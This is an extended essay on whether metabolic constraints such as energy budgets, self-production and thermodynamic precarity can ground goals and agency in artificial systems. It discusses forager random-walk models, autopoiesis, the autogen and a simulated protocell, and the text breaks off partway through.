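# Metabolic constraints as a basis for agency in artificial systems: energy budgets, resource acquisition and the emergence of goals

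## What does it mean to base agency on metabolism?

A metabolic account of agency holds that living things have goals because they must keep acquiring energy and matter or fall apart. Metabolism here means how a system takes in energy and matter and uses them to keep producing and repairing itself. Philosophers and biologists developed this idea for organisms. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and machine learning have since asked whether an artificial agent that uses energy and stops when its supply runs out could come to have goals in the way a bacterium seems to.

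Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, an early book on cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), called thermostats goal-seeking because the temperature follows the control setting wherever an operator moves it. A thermostat that holds a bath at 30 °C when its owner wants 37 °C fails only by the owner's standard, since the device lasts just as long at either temperature. A bacterium that fails to reach sugar runs out of energy and dies, whether or not anyone wanted it to live. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that it makes sense to say a bacterium failed to climb a sugar gradient, but little sense to say a planet failed to follow its orbit.

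A norm is a standard by which behaviour succeeds or fails. It is derived if a designer, user or observer sets it, and intrinsic if the system's own organisation does. Barandiaran and Egbert classify the norms of robots, cars and coffee machines as derived, because the same object can be broken for one purpose and perfectly good for another, and nothing inside it determines whether it is broken. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the same conclusion about AI systems that learn from labelled examples, whose only standard of success is the labels people gave them.

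The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers a rival account of norms in nature, based on evolutionary history, in which an organ is defective if it no longer works in the way that selection favoured. Barandiaran and Egbert argue instead that selection favoured the organ because it already helped to maintain the organism. On Millikan's view, an evolving program might acquire norms from its ancestry alone, whereas on the metabolic view norms depend only on how a system maintains itself now.

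### A forager with an energy budget

One of the simplest artificial cases comes from physics. Bénichou and Redner (2014), in *Depletion-Controlled Starvation of a Diffusing Forager*, simulated a walker that moves at random on a grid where every site starts with one unit of food. The walker carries a store of S units. A step onto an empty site uses one unit. A step onto food refills the store to S and permanently empties the site. The walker starves and the run ends when the store reaches zero.

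The store is an energy budget, a limited supply that an artificial agent uses up by acting and must refill. In other systems, the budget may stand for computing steps or money. The rule that ends the run at zero is a metabolic constraint, because it makes the agent's continued operation depend on its budget. The end of the run is the agent's death, though the word implies nothing here about experience. The store is also the walker's one essential variable, a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to survive. Viability is a system's ability to go on existing, and the viable region is the set of conditions in which it can. For the walker, that region is any level of the store above zero.

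The walker's lifetime depends on its surroundings as much as on S. If each step had a fixed chance λ of landing on an empty site, the mean lifetime would be (1 − λ^S) / ((1 − λ) × λ^S), or about 2.5 × 10^30 steps for S = 100 and λ = 1/2. On a line, the walker starves much sooner because it eats outward from its starting point, creating a widening stretch of empty sites. Bénichou and Redner found a mean lifetime of about 3.27 × S in this case, or some 327 steps for S = 100, with food eaten at only about 29 sites.

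*Role of Depletion on the Dynamics of a Diffusing Forager* (2016) calls S the walker's "metabolic capacity", but the walker has no metabolism in the sense above. It spends and refills a number, and doesn't use it to build or repair anything. It also moves the same way whether it has just eaten or is one step from starving, so it lacks homeostasis. Homeostasis means keeping essential variables near a preferred value, called the set point, as a mammal does when it shivers in the cold.

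A system is precarious if it decays unless its own activity keeps renewing it. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) distinguishes rocks, which stay as they are once formed, from tornadoes, which last only while energy flows through them. Unlike a cell, a tornado can do nothing to survive when the weather changes. The walker dies without food, but only because a line of code stops it, not because anything in it decays.

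### From Ashby to Di Paolo

The idea that survival gives organisms their norms is older than computing. Barandiaran and Egbert trace it from Aristotle and Kant to the physiologists Claude Bernard, who described the body's internal environment, and Walter Cannon, who developed the concept of homeostasis. Ashby made it general enough to apply to any machine. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 mm of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Blood pressure, unlike hair length, is therefore an essential variable. An experimenter can tell the two kinds apart by changing each variable and watching whether the animal recovers.

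Ashby built his definitions on this. An animal survives as long as no essential variable leaves its limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. Blood glucose was one of his examples. When it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver releases glucose and appetite rises; when it climbs too high, insulin, the muscles and the kidneys bring it down. A cat that has learned how far to sit from a fire keeps its skin temperature within limits by moving its whole body. The definitions were attractive because none of this requires a mind. But they depend only on whether variables stay within limits. They don't specify who set the limits or why crossing them should matter to the system itself, so they do little to distinguish the thermostat from the cat.

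In one of the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, the philosopher Hans Jonas described life as an organising form that has itself for a goal and stays independent of its matter by constantly exchanging it. Unlike a stone, which remains the same stone by keeping its atoms, an organism has to replace its own, so its existence depends on an activity that can fail. In a 1968 essay, Jonas wrote that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. He also saw a drawback in this, which he called needful freedom. Barandiaran explains the phrase as meaning that the more an organism can do, the more it needs.

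In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named self-production "autopoiesis" and defined it more exactly. Autopoiesis is the organisation of a system whose processes produce the parts and the boundary that make those processes possible. In a cell, chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than itself. The concept is still used, often with additions. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) places autopoiesis within the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's wider theory of self-producing systems and draws on Mark Bickhard for its account of norms.

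*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) adds adaptivity to autopoiesis, or self-production. Self-production is all or nothing. A cell drifting towards a poison and a cell swimming away from it both produce themselves equally until one of them dies. Autopoiesis alone therefore distinguishes alive from dead but can't explain how a living cell could be doing badly. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to distinguish, while still viable, tendencies that lead towards the edge of its viable region from tendencies that lead away, and to counteract the dangerous ones in time. Falling sugar can then be bad for a cell that is still alive. Adaptivity also gives an action a beginning and an end. It begins when the system senses a negative tendency and ends when the system has reversed that tendency and the response switches off.

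The simulated walker has nothing of the kind. Its prospects worsen with every empty step, and no part of it responds.

A sceptic can reply, with David Hume, that no "ought" follows from an "is": a cell will die without sugar, but why should it follow that the cell ought to find some? Barandiaran and Egbert borrow an answer from Kant. The norm comes from the conditions that make the cell possible at all, and so an observer does not have to supply it. This does not show that the cell ought to exist. It does explain how a limit can belong to the cell, which is all the metabolic account requires at this stage. [How a metabolism might set such limits in detail is a matter for protocell models, simulations of very simple cell-like chemistry.]

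### Three conditions for minimal agency

Working in this tradition, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009) that a minimal agent must meet three conditions. It must be a distinct individual, it must act on its surroundings, and it must do so according to norms of its own.

To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only for the person who works there. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for a network of processes in which each one depends on another, supports another, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

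They call the next condition interactional asymmetry: the system must be a source of what passes between it and its environment. One might expect a theory with roots in metabolism to measure this by energy, so that whoever pays for a movement performs it. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that, because a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work and still steers. Their own proposal begins with a system in state S (here a state, not the walker's store) and an environment in state E that continually affect each other:

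dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), both under a set of conditions Q.

So far the relation between the two sides is symmetric. It becomes asymmetric when the system's own state changes p, one of the conditions in Q. This further relation, Δp = H(S), holds only for a time. A diver and a person who slips off the same cliff fall in almost the same way, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing to falling.

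The normativity condition requires the system to regulate the interaction by a norm that its own organisation generates. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate inside a genuine individual, but they are not actions because no such norm regulates them. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten's own norm is satisfied, but the mother does the regulating. A bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming towards food meets every condition. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that life is sufficient for agency, but they do not think it is necessary and allow that other self-sustaining networks, such as habits, could also support it.

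The walker is at best a rudimentary individual. It consists of a position and a counter that depend weakly on each other, since the walker can step only while the counter is positive and can refill the counter only by stepping. But the program imposes this dependence, and without the starvation rule neither part would run down. The programmer also drew the boundary between the walker and the grid.

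The plain walker fails the asymmetry condition because its steps are random and its own state doesn't affect them. In *Starvation Dynamics of a Greedy Forager*, Bhat, Redner and Bénichou (2017) let the walker detect food at neighbouring sites and gave it a greed parameter G between −1 and 1. On a line, with food on one side and an empty site on the other, this walker steps towards the food with probability (1 + G)/2. Its path now depends on what lies next to it, but G stays the same whether its energy store is full or almost empty. A forager whose greed rose as its store fell would come much closer to regulating its own interactions with the grid.

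Normativity is harder to establish. The walker stops when its energy store reaches zero, but the programmer chose that limit and could have let the walk continue with a negative store, whereas nobody chose the limits of a cell. The walker's norm therefore seems to derive from the programmer, though it is disputed whether every simulated energy budget must have this defect. A physical body does not settle the matter, because robots, as Barandiaran notes, depend on people for their design and continued existence.

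Some theorists would require even more for agency. *A Matter of Time* (2026) counts a bias towards staying viable as goal-directedness, even without conscious intention. But it reserves agency in the strong sense for systems that adjust their behaviour in light of what has not yet happened, so a system could have goals without being an agent in this sense.

### Three claims about energy and goals

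Writers who say that metabolism grounds agency may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that an energy budget shapes behaviour. An experimenter can test it by changing the budget and watching what the agent does, but the survivors' behaviour can be misleading. Bénichou and Redner found that in two dimensions the longest-lived walkers trace stringy paths that stay close to food. These walkers may seem to prefer being near food, but all the walkers moved by the same blind rule, and those on unlucky paths starved. Even for agents this simple, staying alive is a different goal from eating at the first chance. Bhat and colleagues found that on a line, a forager that tends to turn away from adjacent food can live substantially longer than an indifferent one, unless the aversion is nearly total. This is probably because a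 meal refills the energy store to the same level, S, however much was left, so eating early wastes food and widens the foodless region around the forager.

A stronger claim is that an energy budget can give an agent goals that nobody specified. A designer provides the budget, the metabolic constraint and a process of learning or selection, and food-seeking or hoarding appears without an instruction or reward that specifies it. The greedy forager is not evidence for this, because Bhat and colleagues wrote its bias towards food into the rules. A delivery robot that learns to recharge so that it can finish its assigned round has acquired an instrumental goal, which is one that serves another goal. It would be more surprising if an agent with no task came to treat staying in operation as a final goal, pursued for its own sake.

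The strongest claim is that the energy budget makes such goals the agent's own and their norms intrinsic. Behaviour alone can't establish this. Two foragers might follow identical paths, one because a designer rewarded it for eating and the other because eating keeps its parts in repair. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore trust studies of a system's internal organisation much more than judgements based only on behaviour. For an artificial agent, that means asking whether an empty energy store causes it to disintegrate for lack of repair or causes a program to switch it off.

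## Does thermodynamics explain why living things have goals?

Unlike the simulated walker, a starving cell decays. This is due to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise to a maximum. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system's parts amount to the same overall state. If 100 gas molecules move freely in a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. The molecules spread out because there are far more ways to be spread out than bunched together, not because a force drives them apart. Similarly, very few of the possible arrangements of a cell's molecules make a living cell, so random jostling tends to ruin the arrangement it has.

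A cell must do work to maintain that arrangement, which takes free energy. At constant temperature and volume, free energy is F = U − TS, where U is a system's energy, T its temperature and S its entropy, and the fall in F is the most work that a process can deliver. A bath at room temperature contains plenty of energy, but none of it can do work, so nothing could live off its warmth. Many organisms live on the free energy released when sugar reacts with oxygen.

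The physicist Erwin Schrödinger made this point in *What Is Life?* (1944), where he described organisms as feeding on "negative entropy". (He later wrote that for an audience of physicists alone he would have spoken of free energy.) The chemist Ilya Prigogine's bookkeeping makes the idea exact. The entropy of an open system changes by

dS = d_iS + d_eS,

where d_iS is the entropy that the system's own processes produce, which is never negative, and d_eS is the entropy that enters or leaves with heat and matter. An organism can keep S steady only if it sends out as much entropy as it produces.

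Thermodynamics explains why organisms need food, but a refrigerator also uses free energy and gives off heat to keep itself in an unlikely state, and nobody credits it with goals of its own.

### From convection cells to replicators

Order can arise from a flow of energy alone, without a designer. When a thin layer of oil is gently heated from below, heat passes upwards by conduction and the oil stays still. With stronger heating, small fluctuations grow until the layer forms a regular pattern of Bénard cells, in which warm oil rises and cooler oil sinks. As Barandiaran explains, the cells carry heat upwards faster than conduction did, and their pattern helps keep the molecules moving in step. The pattern disappears when the heating stops. Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures because they last only while they dissipate energy.

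The physicist Jeremy England asked in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) how the second law of thermodynamics constrains things that copy themselves. He started from the principle that any molecular process can in theory run backwards. The more likely the process is to run forwards than backwards, the more entropy it produces. The review *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) gives the exact relation, in which the entropy produced along a path is the logarithm of the ratio of the path's probability to that of its reversal.

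England applied this to a population of n replicators, each of which makes copies at rate g and decays at rate δ, so that n(t) = n(0)e^((g − δ)t). He took decay to mean that a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. Over a short time, the probability of a copying event is then proportional to g and that of its reversal to δ, which gives

βΔq + Δs_int ≥ ln(g/δ).

Here Δq is the heat released in making one copy, Δs_int is the change in internal entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant k, and β is 1/kT. If copying is a million times faster than decay, the right-hand side is about 13.8, so a replicator whose internal entropy does not change must release at least 13.8 kT of heat per copy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that this minimum falls to zero only when g equals δ and the population stops growing. A more durable replicator has a lower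 δ, so the minimum heat it must release is higher. England applied the bound to RNA and to the division of the bacterium *E. coli*.

*Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues, within England's own framework, that the bound can't apply to self-replicators at all. A replicator cannot both copy itself and decay into its ingredients at fixed rates per individual without violating thermodynamics. In the simplest copying reaction, one replicator plus ingredients becomes two replicators. The exact reverse requires two replicators to meet, so its rate depends on n² rather than n, where n is the number of replicators. A single replicator falling apart by itself is a different reaction, so the ratio of the growth rate g to the decay rate δ doesn't compare a process with its reverse.

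This objection does not contradict the second law, and copying still uses free energy. But even a valid bound would only set the minimum free energy needed for replication. It would not make replication likely, and it would apply equally to replicators with and without goals.

Later research by England and others dealt with systems that an outside energy source keeps driving, as sunlight drives chemistry on the Earth's surface. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, interpret this research as showing that such systems tend to get better at absorbing and dissipating work. That is a generous reading, because where a driven system ends up also depends on the energies of its possible states and the barriers between them. Hamidi and Deacon also use the research to distinguish a bacterium from a campfire, by separating the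 absorbed work that moves a system into an organised, improbable state from the work that is wasted. They add that the theory does not explain how a system comes to use its energy to reach such a state.

### Why a flame seems to have no goals

Depending on a flow of energy does not seem to be enough to give something goals. Bacteria depend on one, but so do flames, convection cells and hurricanes. A candle flame even helps to sustain itself, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Yet it would be odd to say that a candle in a draught is failing at something, as we could if the flame had goals.

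Rod Swenson, a theorist in ecological psychology, holds that a system takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest, and that this tendency underlies the striving of organisms. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami reply in *Making mind matter with irruption theory* that for an organism the fastest route to equilibrium is death. Swenson answers that living things use stored energy and information to reach distant energy sources that would otherwise go unused. But this doesn't explain where the stored energy and information came from, and a law that acts on local, present differences cannot select a path based on how much energy it will dissipate later. Froese and colleagues also cite simulations of convection as a counterexample to Swenson's law.

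*A Matter of Time* raises a similar problem for theories that base agency on minimising "free energy". The term is used here in a statistical sense, as a rough measure of how badly a system's internal model fits its inputs. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms can all have a steady state that fits such a description. A theory of agency still has to explain when a system regenerates its own organisation and when its norms depend on its continued existence.

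Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, distinguish between terminal and target-directed processes. A terminal process runs until outside conditions allow it to go no further, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea. A target-directed process does work to reach a state that those conditions would not produce by themselves. They class dissipative structures, such as convection cells, as terminal, partly because the heating and the liquid together determine a convection cell's form, and partly because such structures use up the differences, such as those in temperature, that sustain them. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because bacteria in a sealed flask also use up their sugar and starve, while a convection cell can last as long as the stove stays on. It would be better to distinguish the two kinds of process by what the system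 does when conditions change.

*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes the philosopher Mark Bickhard's distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame shows simple self-maintenance. It sustains its own combustion but can't change what it does when the air runs short. A bacterium shows recursive self-maintenance. It senses whether conditions are improving, and if they aren't, it tumbles and swims off in another direction. Swimming and tumbling help keep it alive under different conditions, and the bacterium switches between them.

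Switching alone is not enough. Many gas boilers have a sensor that detects when the flame goes out and triggers a spark to relight it. Together, the flame and boiler switch between processes in a way that keeps the flame burning. But the flame did not make the sensor or the spark plug, and if either breaks, an engineer has to replace it.

### Work that rebuilds its own machinery

In *The Adjacent Possible*, a contribution to the online magazine Edge, the biologist Stuart Kauffman asked what a physical system must be to act on its own behalf. He said he was not sure, but proposed that it must be able to replicate and to perform a thermodynamic work cycle, in which it uses energy to do work and returns to a state from which it can do so again. His example was a bacterium's flagellum, the rotating tail that drives it towards glucose. He maintained that all free-living cells meet this definition,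 apart from a few odd exceptions.

A car engine also performs work cycles. Its cylinder confines the burning fuel, which would otherwise expand in every direction, and makes it push the piston. The cylinder is a constraint, something that channels energy into work while staying roughly the same. Making the cylinder took work, but the engine didn't do that work. A cell, by contrast, uses energy from food to build its own constraints, the membranes and enzymes that channel its energy. Kauffman called this loop a work–constraint cycle.

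The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio extended the idea to whole networks. A system has closure of constraints if its constraints depend on one another for their existence and renewal, as a cell's enzymes and membrane do. Unlike Kauffman's definition, this one doesn't require replication, so it doesn't exclude a mule, which can't reproduce but still looks for food. It also distinguishes the bacterium from the boiler and from the Bénard cell, whose dish and heater come from outside.

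Hinrichs and colleagues test this boundary with dusty plasmas, which are ionised gases containing small charged grains. The grains repel one another, but a steady flow of ions and electrons onto their surfaces can create attractions strong enough to hold them in strings or helices. The helix channels the flow that holds it together, and if the flow stops, the grains disperse. Hinrichs and colleagues argue that such a structure has a form of closure and meets the physical conditions for minimal autonomy, although they do not claim that it is alive. It carries no hereditary information, and in the laboratory it depends on a voltage and gas flow that the experimenters supply.

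Someone who bases norms on closure alone must therefore either accept that a dust helix can succeed or fail, or demand a stricter kind of closure. Bickhard's distinction suggests a third option, which is to require recursive self-maintenance as well as closure. Plasma strings rearrange themselves as the flow around them changes, but that falls well short of the bacterium's switch from one activity to another when conditions get worse. The two requirements seem to be separate, and the bacterium is a clear case of agency partly because it meets both.

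### The autogen

The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has tried to show how closure could arise from chemistry that lacks it. His model system, the autogen, resembles a virus that needs no host. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe how it would probably behave but report no experiment. The autogen combines two processes, each of which would soon stop if it ran alone.

In mutual catalysis, molecule A speeds up the formation of B from raw materials, and B speeds up the formation of A. More A makes more B, which makes more A, so both multiply at an accelerating rate. The process eventually stops when they use up the raw materials nearby or drift too far apart to react.

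The other process is the self-assembly of a container. Some molecules fit together like tiles to form a closed shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. As the shell grows, it uses up the free molecules in the surrounding liquid. Once these become scarce, molecules detach from the shell as fast as others attach, and growth may stop before the shell is complete.

Now suppose that mutual catalysis also produces the shell molecule as a by-product. The sequence would then run as follows:

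1. A and B multiply, and shell molecules accumulate around them.
2. Shells form most readily where catalysis is fastest, because the supply of shell molecules is greatest there.
3. A shell that forms in such a place is likely to enclose some A and B.
4. The closed shell keeps A and B together but shuts out raw materials, so catalysis stops before it has used up everything outside.
5. If heat or a collision breaks the shell where raw materials are available, A and B react again and produce more shell molecules, and a new shell forms.

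If the contents spread out before new shells close, the break may leave two or more autogens instead of one, so repair and reproduction are the same process. Each part supplies a condition that the other needs and keeps the other from running to completion. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this mutual dependence a hologenic, or whole-producing, constraint. The constraint can outlast every molecule in the original autogen, much as an organism outlasts its matter in Jonas's account.

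An autogen differs from a flame in that a dormant autogen keeps the means of starting again, whereas a flame that goes out leaves nothing that will relight itself when fuel returns. But Froese and colleagues object that the model replaces a tendency towards maximum flow with a tendency towards no flow. An autogen becomes inert and stays so until something outside breaks it. Deacon has acknowledged that it cannot initiate behaviour and defends this as a deliberate simplification. By Di Paolo's standard it also lacks adaptivity, because it doesn't detect a weakening shell and reinforce it in time. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) likewise finds that an intact autogen cannot tell better conditions from worse ones.

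Froese and colleagues also propose a participation criterion, which says that a measurement must in principle be able to distinguish behaviour directed at an end from behaviour that is not. They argue that the autogen fails this test because its chemistry fully accounts for what it does, so calling it goal-directed adds nothing. Yet a chemist could measure a difference between a mixture in which catalysis produces shell molecules and one in which it doesn't, since only the first would recover from damage. Froese and colleagues, however, require the goal itself to have a physical effect beyond that of the chemical organisation. They suggest that this effect might appear as extra unpredictability in an organism's physiology, but admit that this is speculative. Anyone who thinks that a bacterium's goals consist in how its chemistry is organised has little reason to accept so strict a test.

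Hamidi and Deacon use the autogen to criticise Thermina, a model of minimal agency that Miguel Aguilera and Barandiaran presented in 2024. Thermina uses stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems in which random fluctuations matter. Sustained entropy production is the sign that it is in its self-maintaining state. Hamidi and Deacon argue that the model depends on an external "charger" and a geometry that makes dissipation productive by construction, so the circular constraint that an account of agency ought to explain is already built in. An autogen would have to produce that constraint itself.

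Neither Aguilera nor Barandiaran appears to have published a reply. The criticism is a serious one by Barandiaran's own standards, since he holds that the search for the origins of agency must look for systems that control some of their own boundary conditions. But a model can assume a constraint in order to study its effects, as long as nobody presents it as an account of the constraint's origin. The autogen also relies on a convenient assumption, since Deacon stipulates that the by-product of catalysis happens to be a molecule that assembles into shells around the catalysts. The model depends heavily on that coincidence, and it's hard to judge how unlikely it is until someone makes such a system in a laboratory.

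### Must the regress end in thermodynamics?

Hamidi and Deacon want the autogen to settle a question about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. An engineer usually decides what counts as reward, so the program's norms are derived. Adding a reward for curiosity only replaces one human choice with another. (Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that any single reward could capture an organism's goals.)

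One way to ground reward is in homeostasis, so that an agent earns reward by bringing an essential variable closer to its set point. The usual explanation for animals' set points is evolution, since ancestors with badly placed set points left fewer descendants. But natural selection requires things that already persist and reproduce. Deacon and García-Valdecasas, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, stress that it also requires more variants than can survive. Building all of those variants takes metabolic work. Hamidi and Deacon conclude that reward depends on set points, set points on evolution, and evolution on self-maintaining systems that it cannot itself explain. They end this regress with a unit that produces and maintains itself against the decay expected under the second law of thermodynamics, and whose norms, in their view, have no further source.

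They deny that a molecule such as RNA could end it instead. They argue that saying the first such molecule arose by luck doesn't explain its origin, and that the molecule would still need a system that can use the information it carries. In the autogen, the self-maintaining system comes first, and molecules that store information develop later.

Selection requires copying and variation, but evolution in general does not seem to require that the things copied maintain themselves. The RNA replicator that England used as an example, made by the biochemists Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, consists of two RNA enzymes that assemble each other from pieces supplied by the experimenters. When variants competed for the same pieces, new combinations arose and came to dominate, even though the molecules had no container and did not repair themselves. Their copying did use free energy, so evolution still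 has a thermodynamic precondition. Hamidi and Deacon could reply that the experimenters did the maintaining, and that there were no experimenters before life began. That would make self-maintenance necessary for the origin of evolution on Earth, which is a narrower, historical claim.

The regress also conflates what had to exist before a norm could arise with what makes it a norm. People need oxygen to make a law against theft, but oxygen does not make theft wrong. A follower of Millikan can agree that selection needed self-maintaining cells to get started and still hold that norms began only with selection. Hamidi and Deacon object that evolution has no purposes and so cannot itself be an agent, but the second law has no purposes either. If they answer that the agent is the self-producing unit rather than the law, Millikan's follower can likewise say it is the evolved organism rather than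 evolution.

Unlike selection history, thermodynamics gives a reason why a cell needs to keep working today, whatever its ancestors did. But the second law applies to a bacterium and a rusting nail alike, so the difference between them must lie in how the bacterium is organised. Hamidi and Deacon call their thermodynamic notion of agency necessary but not sufficient for explaining human agency, and they describe their extension of the autogen to brains as a template for which biological candidates have yet to be found.

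The regress is more persuasive as a warning about set points. An engineer who programs a robot to keep its battery above 40 per cent gives it a standard, but that standard is still the engineer's. The battery obeys the second law, but that doesn't make the standard the robot's own. For the standard to be its own, the robot's processes would have to determine the level below which it could no longer keep itself going.

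## How can a metabolism set a standard of success and steer behaviour by it?

A cell's chemistry sets the level below which the cell can't keep itself going, and Barandiaran and Egbert built a simple model that shows how. They simulated a protocell, or very basic cell, and reduced its metabolism to two concentrations. F is the concentration of food, meaning all the matter and energy the cell can use, and A is the concentration of catalysts, the molecules that drive the cell's reactions.

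Two molecules of A turn one molecule of F into a third molecule of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays into waste:

2A + F ⇌ 3A and A → waste.

A reaction's rate is proportional to the concentrations of the molecules that must meet for it to happen, so the amount of catalyst changes by

dA/dt = −k_b A³/6 + k_f F A²/2 − k_d A.

The terms are, in order, the loss of A through the reverse reaction, the production of new A, and decay. The 6 and the 2 prevent the same meeting of identical molecules from being counted more than once. Barandiaran and Egbert set k_b = 0.45, k_f = 1 and k_d = 1, in arbitrary units.

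### Where the limit comes from

The cell is in equilibrium when gains and losses of A cancel, so that dA/dt = 0. With these constants, the equation becomes

A(−0.075A² + 0.5FA − 1) = 0.

One solution is always A = 0, a cell with no metabolism left. Any others make the bracket zero, which happens when

A = (0.5F ± √(0.25F² − 0.3)) / 0.15.

At F = 1.4 the square root is about 0.436, which gives A ≈ 1.76 and A ≈ 7.57.

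At A = 1, production adds 0.7 units of catalyst per unit of time, but decay and the reverse reaction remove 1.075, so A falls towards zero. At A = 4, production adds 11.2 and the losses are only 8.8, so A rises. At A = 9, the losses exceed production again, so A falls. The equilibrium at 7.57 is therefore stable, as is death at A = 0, since a cell slightly displaced from either returns to it. The equilibrium at 1.76 is unstable because a cell slightly above or below it moves further away.

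The threshold exists because production needs two molecules of the catalyst, A, to meet. Production therefore grows with the square of A's concentration, while decay grows only in proportion to it. When A is scarce, it decays faster than it is produced.

If food is too scarce, there is no such threshold, because every cell dies. The square root has a real value only if 0.25F² is at least 0.3, so F must be at least √1.2, or about 1.095. Below that, a cell runs down however much catalyst it starts with. Solving the bracket for F instead gives the food level at which a given amount of catalyst just holds steady:

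F = 0.15A + 2/A.

A cell with A = 2 needs F = 1.3 to hold steady, while a weaker cell with A = 1 needs richer surroundings, with F = 2.15.

Earlier models mostly didn't derive the standard of success from the metabolism. Following Ashby, modellers usually drew a boundary around the safe values of an animal's essential variables, such as food and water, and then studied what behaviour kept the variables inside it. Randall Beer, who modelled adaptive behaviour in this way, called the separation of behaviour from survival limits "somewhat artificial" but defended it as a way to study behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert accept it for that purpose, but it can't explain where the standard comes from, because a modeller could move the boundary without changing anything else about the animal.

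Barandiaran and Egbert also criticise their own earlier protocells for dying only when they had no catalyst left or their membranes burst. Real organisms pass the point of no recovery well before they fall apart. In the newer model, a cell with A = 1.5 at F = 1.4 is intact and still making catalyst, but it will die unless its food supply improves.

The modellers still chose a reaction that needs two molecules of A because it produces two stable states. If one molecule had been enough, production and decay would both have been proportional to A when catalyst was scarce. Any trace of catalyst would then have grown if food was above a certain level and disappeared if it was below, with no danger line in A. But moving the line in this model, unlike moving a boundary on a chart, means changing how the cell produces itself. This is an advance in explaining how an organisation can set its own limits,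 although it leaves open whether an equation about chemistry can have norms in the way that chemistry might.

### Grading the danger

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the combinations of A and F into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if its food level, F, stays the same. In the precarious region, it is alive but will die unless F changes. In the terminal region, it is still alive but nothing can save it, because food can't enter fast enough, for example because a membrane limits the rate. At A = 0, the cell is dead.

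Di Paolo added adaptivity to explain how a living cell could be doing badly, but Barandiaran and Egbert object that his definition does not specify how close to the edge of its viable region a system must be before its response counts as adaptive. They propose a normative field, which gives, for each point in the precarious region, the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the cell back to viability before it became terminal.

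The required increase is large when the cell is short of both food and catalyst, but small when it is short only of food, because a cell with plenty of catalyst has time to recover. Two cells in the same poor surroundings can therefore be doing badly to different degrees, and the required increase quantifies the difference.

The field summarises what would happen to the cell under other conditions. It does not push the cell, and Barandiaran and Egbert say that norms in this sense have no causal effect of their own. This account would not satisfy Froese and colleagues, who require a goal itself to make a physical difference. The lack of causal effect is less of a problem for anyone who thinks a norm can be a fact about a system without being one of its working parts, just as a bridge's maximum safe load is a fact about the bridge even when it is empty.

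### When movement counts as following the norm

So far the protocell has a norm but does not act on it. The philosopher Georges Canguilhem distinguished establishing norms from following them, and Barandiaran and Egbert wanted a model of both. They gave the protocell a body that could swim and placed it where food became scarcer with distance from the centre.

Movement towards or away from chemicals is called chemotaxis. *E. coli* turns its flagella one way to run in a roughly straight line and the other way to tumble, which leaves it facing a random direction. It tumbles less often while conditions are improving, so on average it drifts towards food. The simulated cell likewise measured F, with some random error, and ran while F seemed to be rising and tumbled when F seemed to be falling.

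Barandiaran and Egbert define norm-following as behaviour by the system whose effect correlates positively with the normative field. In their model, a cell in the precarious region follows the norm when it moves towards more food. One simulated cell twice moved the wrong way and still recovered. Another drifted away from the food at first, then turned towards it, but died because its catalyst was already too low. The definition therefore separates following a norm from succeeding.

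The difference is easier to calculate in a version without random error, where the cell swims straight towards the richest point. At distance x from that point, F = 2e^(−x²), and x shrinks at a rate of 0.1x. Suppose the cell starts where F = 1, which is too little food for any cell to live on permanently. If it starts with A = 4, its catalyst dips to about 3.7 and begins to recover after roughly 0.7 units of time, when the food level has passed 1.1. If it starts with A = 1, it can't survive, because even at the richest point, where F = 2, it would need more than about 1.09 units of catalyst, and its supply only falls along the way. In Barandiaran and Egbert's terms, the stronger cell is in the adaptive region, where behaviour can save it, and the weaker one is in the futile region, although both follow the norm throughout.

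The weakness of this swimming is that the cell responds to F alone, so it steers by the same rule whether it is starving or thriving. The rule works because more food is always better in this model. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a system can follow its norm "blindly", without the processes that establish the norm influencing what it does. They don't claim to have modelled an agent, and they doubt whether one self-producing reaction is enough to make a distinct individual. For the cell not to steer blindly, its behaviour would have to depend on A.

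### A bacterium without food sensors

Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, had already built a simulated bacterium of that kind. Its metabolism used one resource for energy and another as material to make more of its own catalyst, which also decayed. The bacterium had no receptors for either resource. Its chance of tumbling at each step was proportional to its catalyst level.

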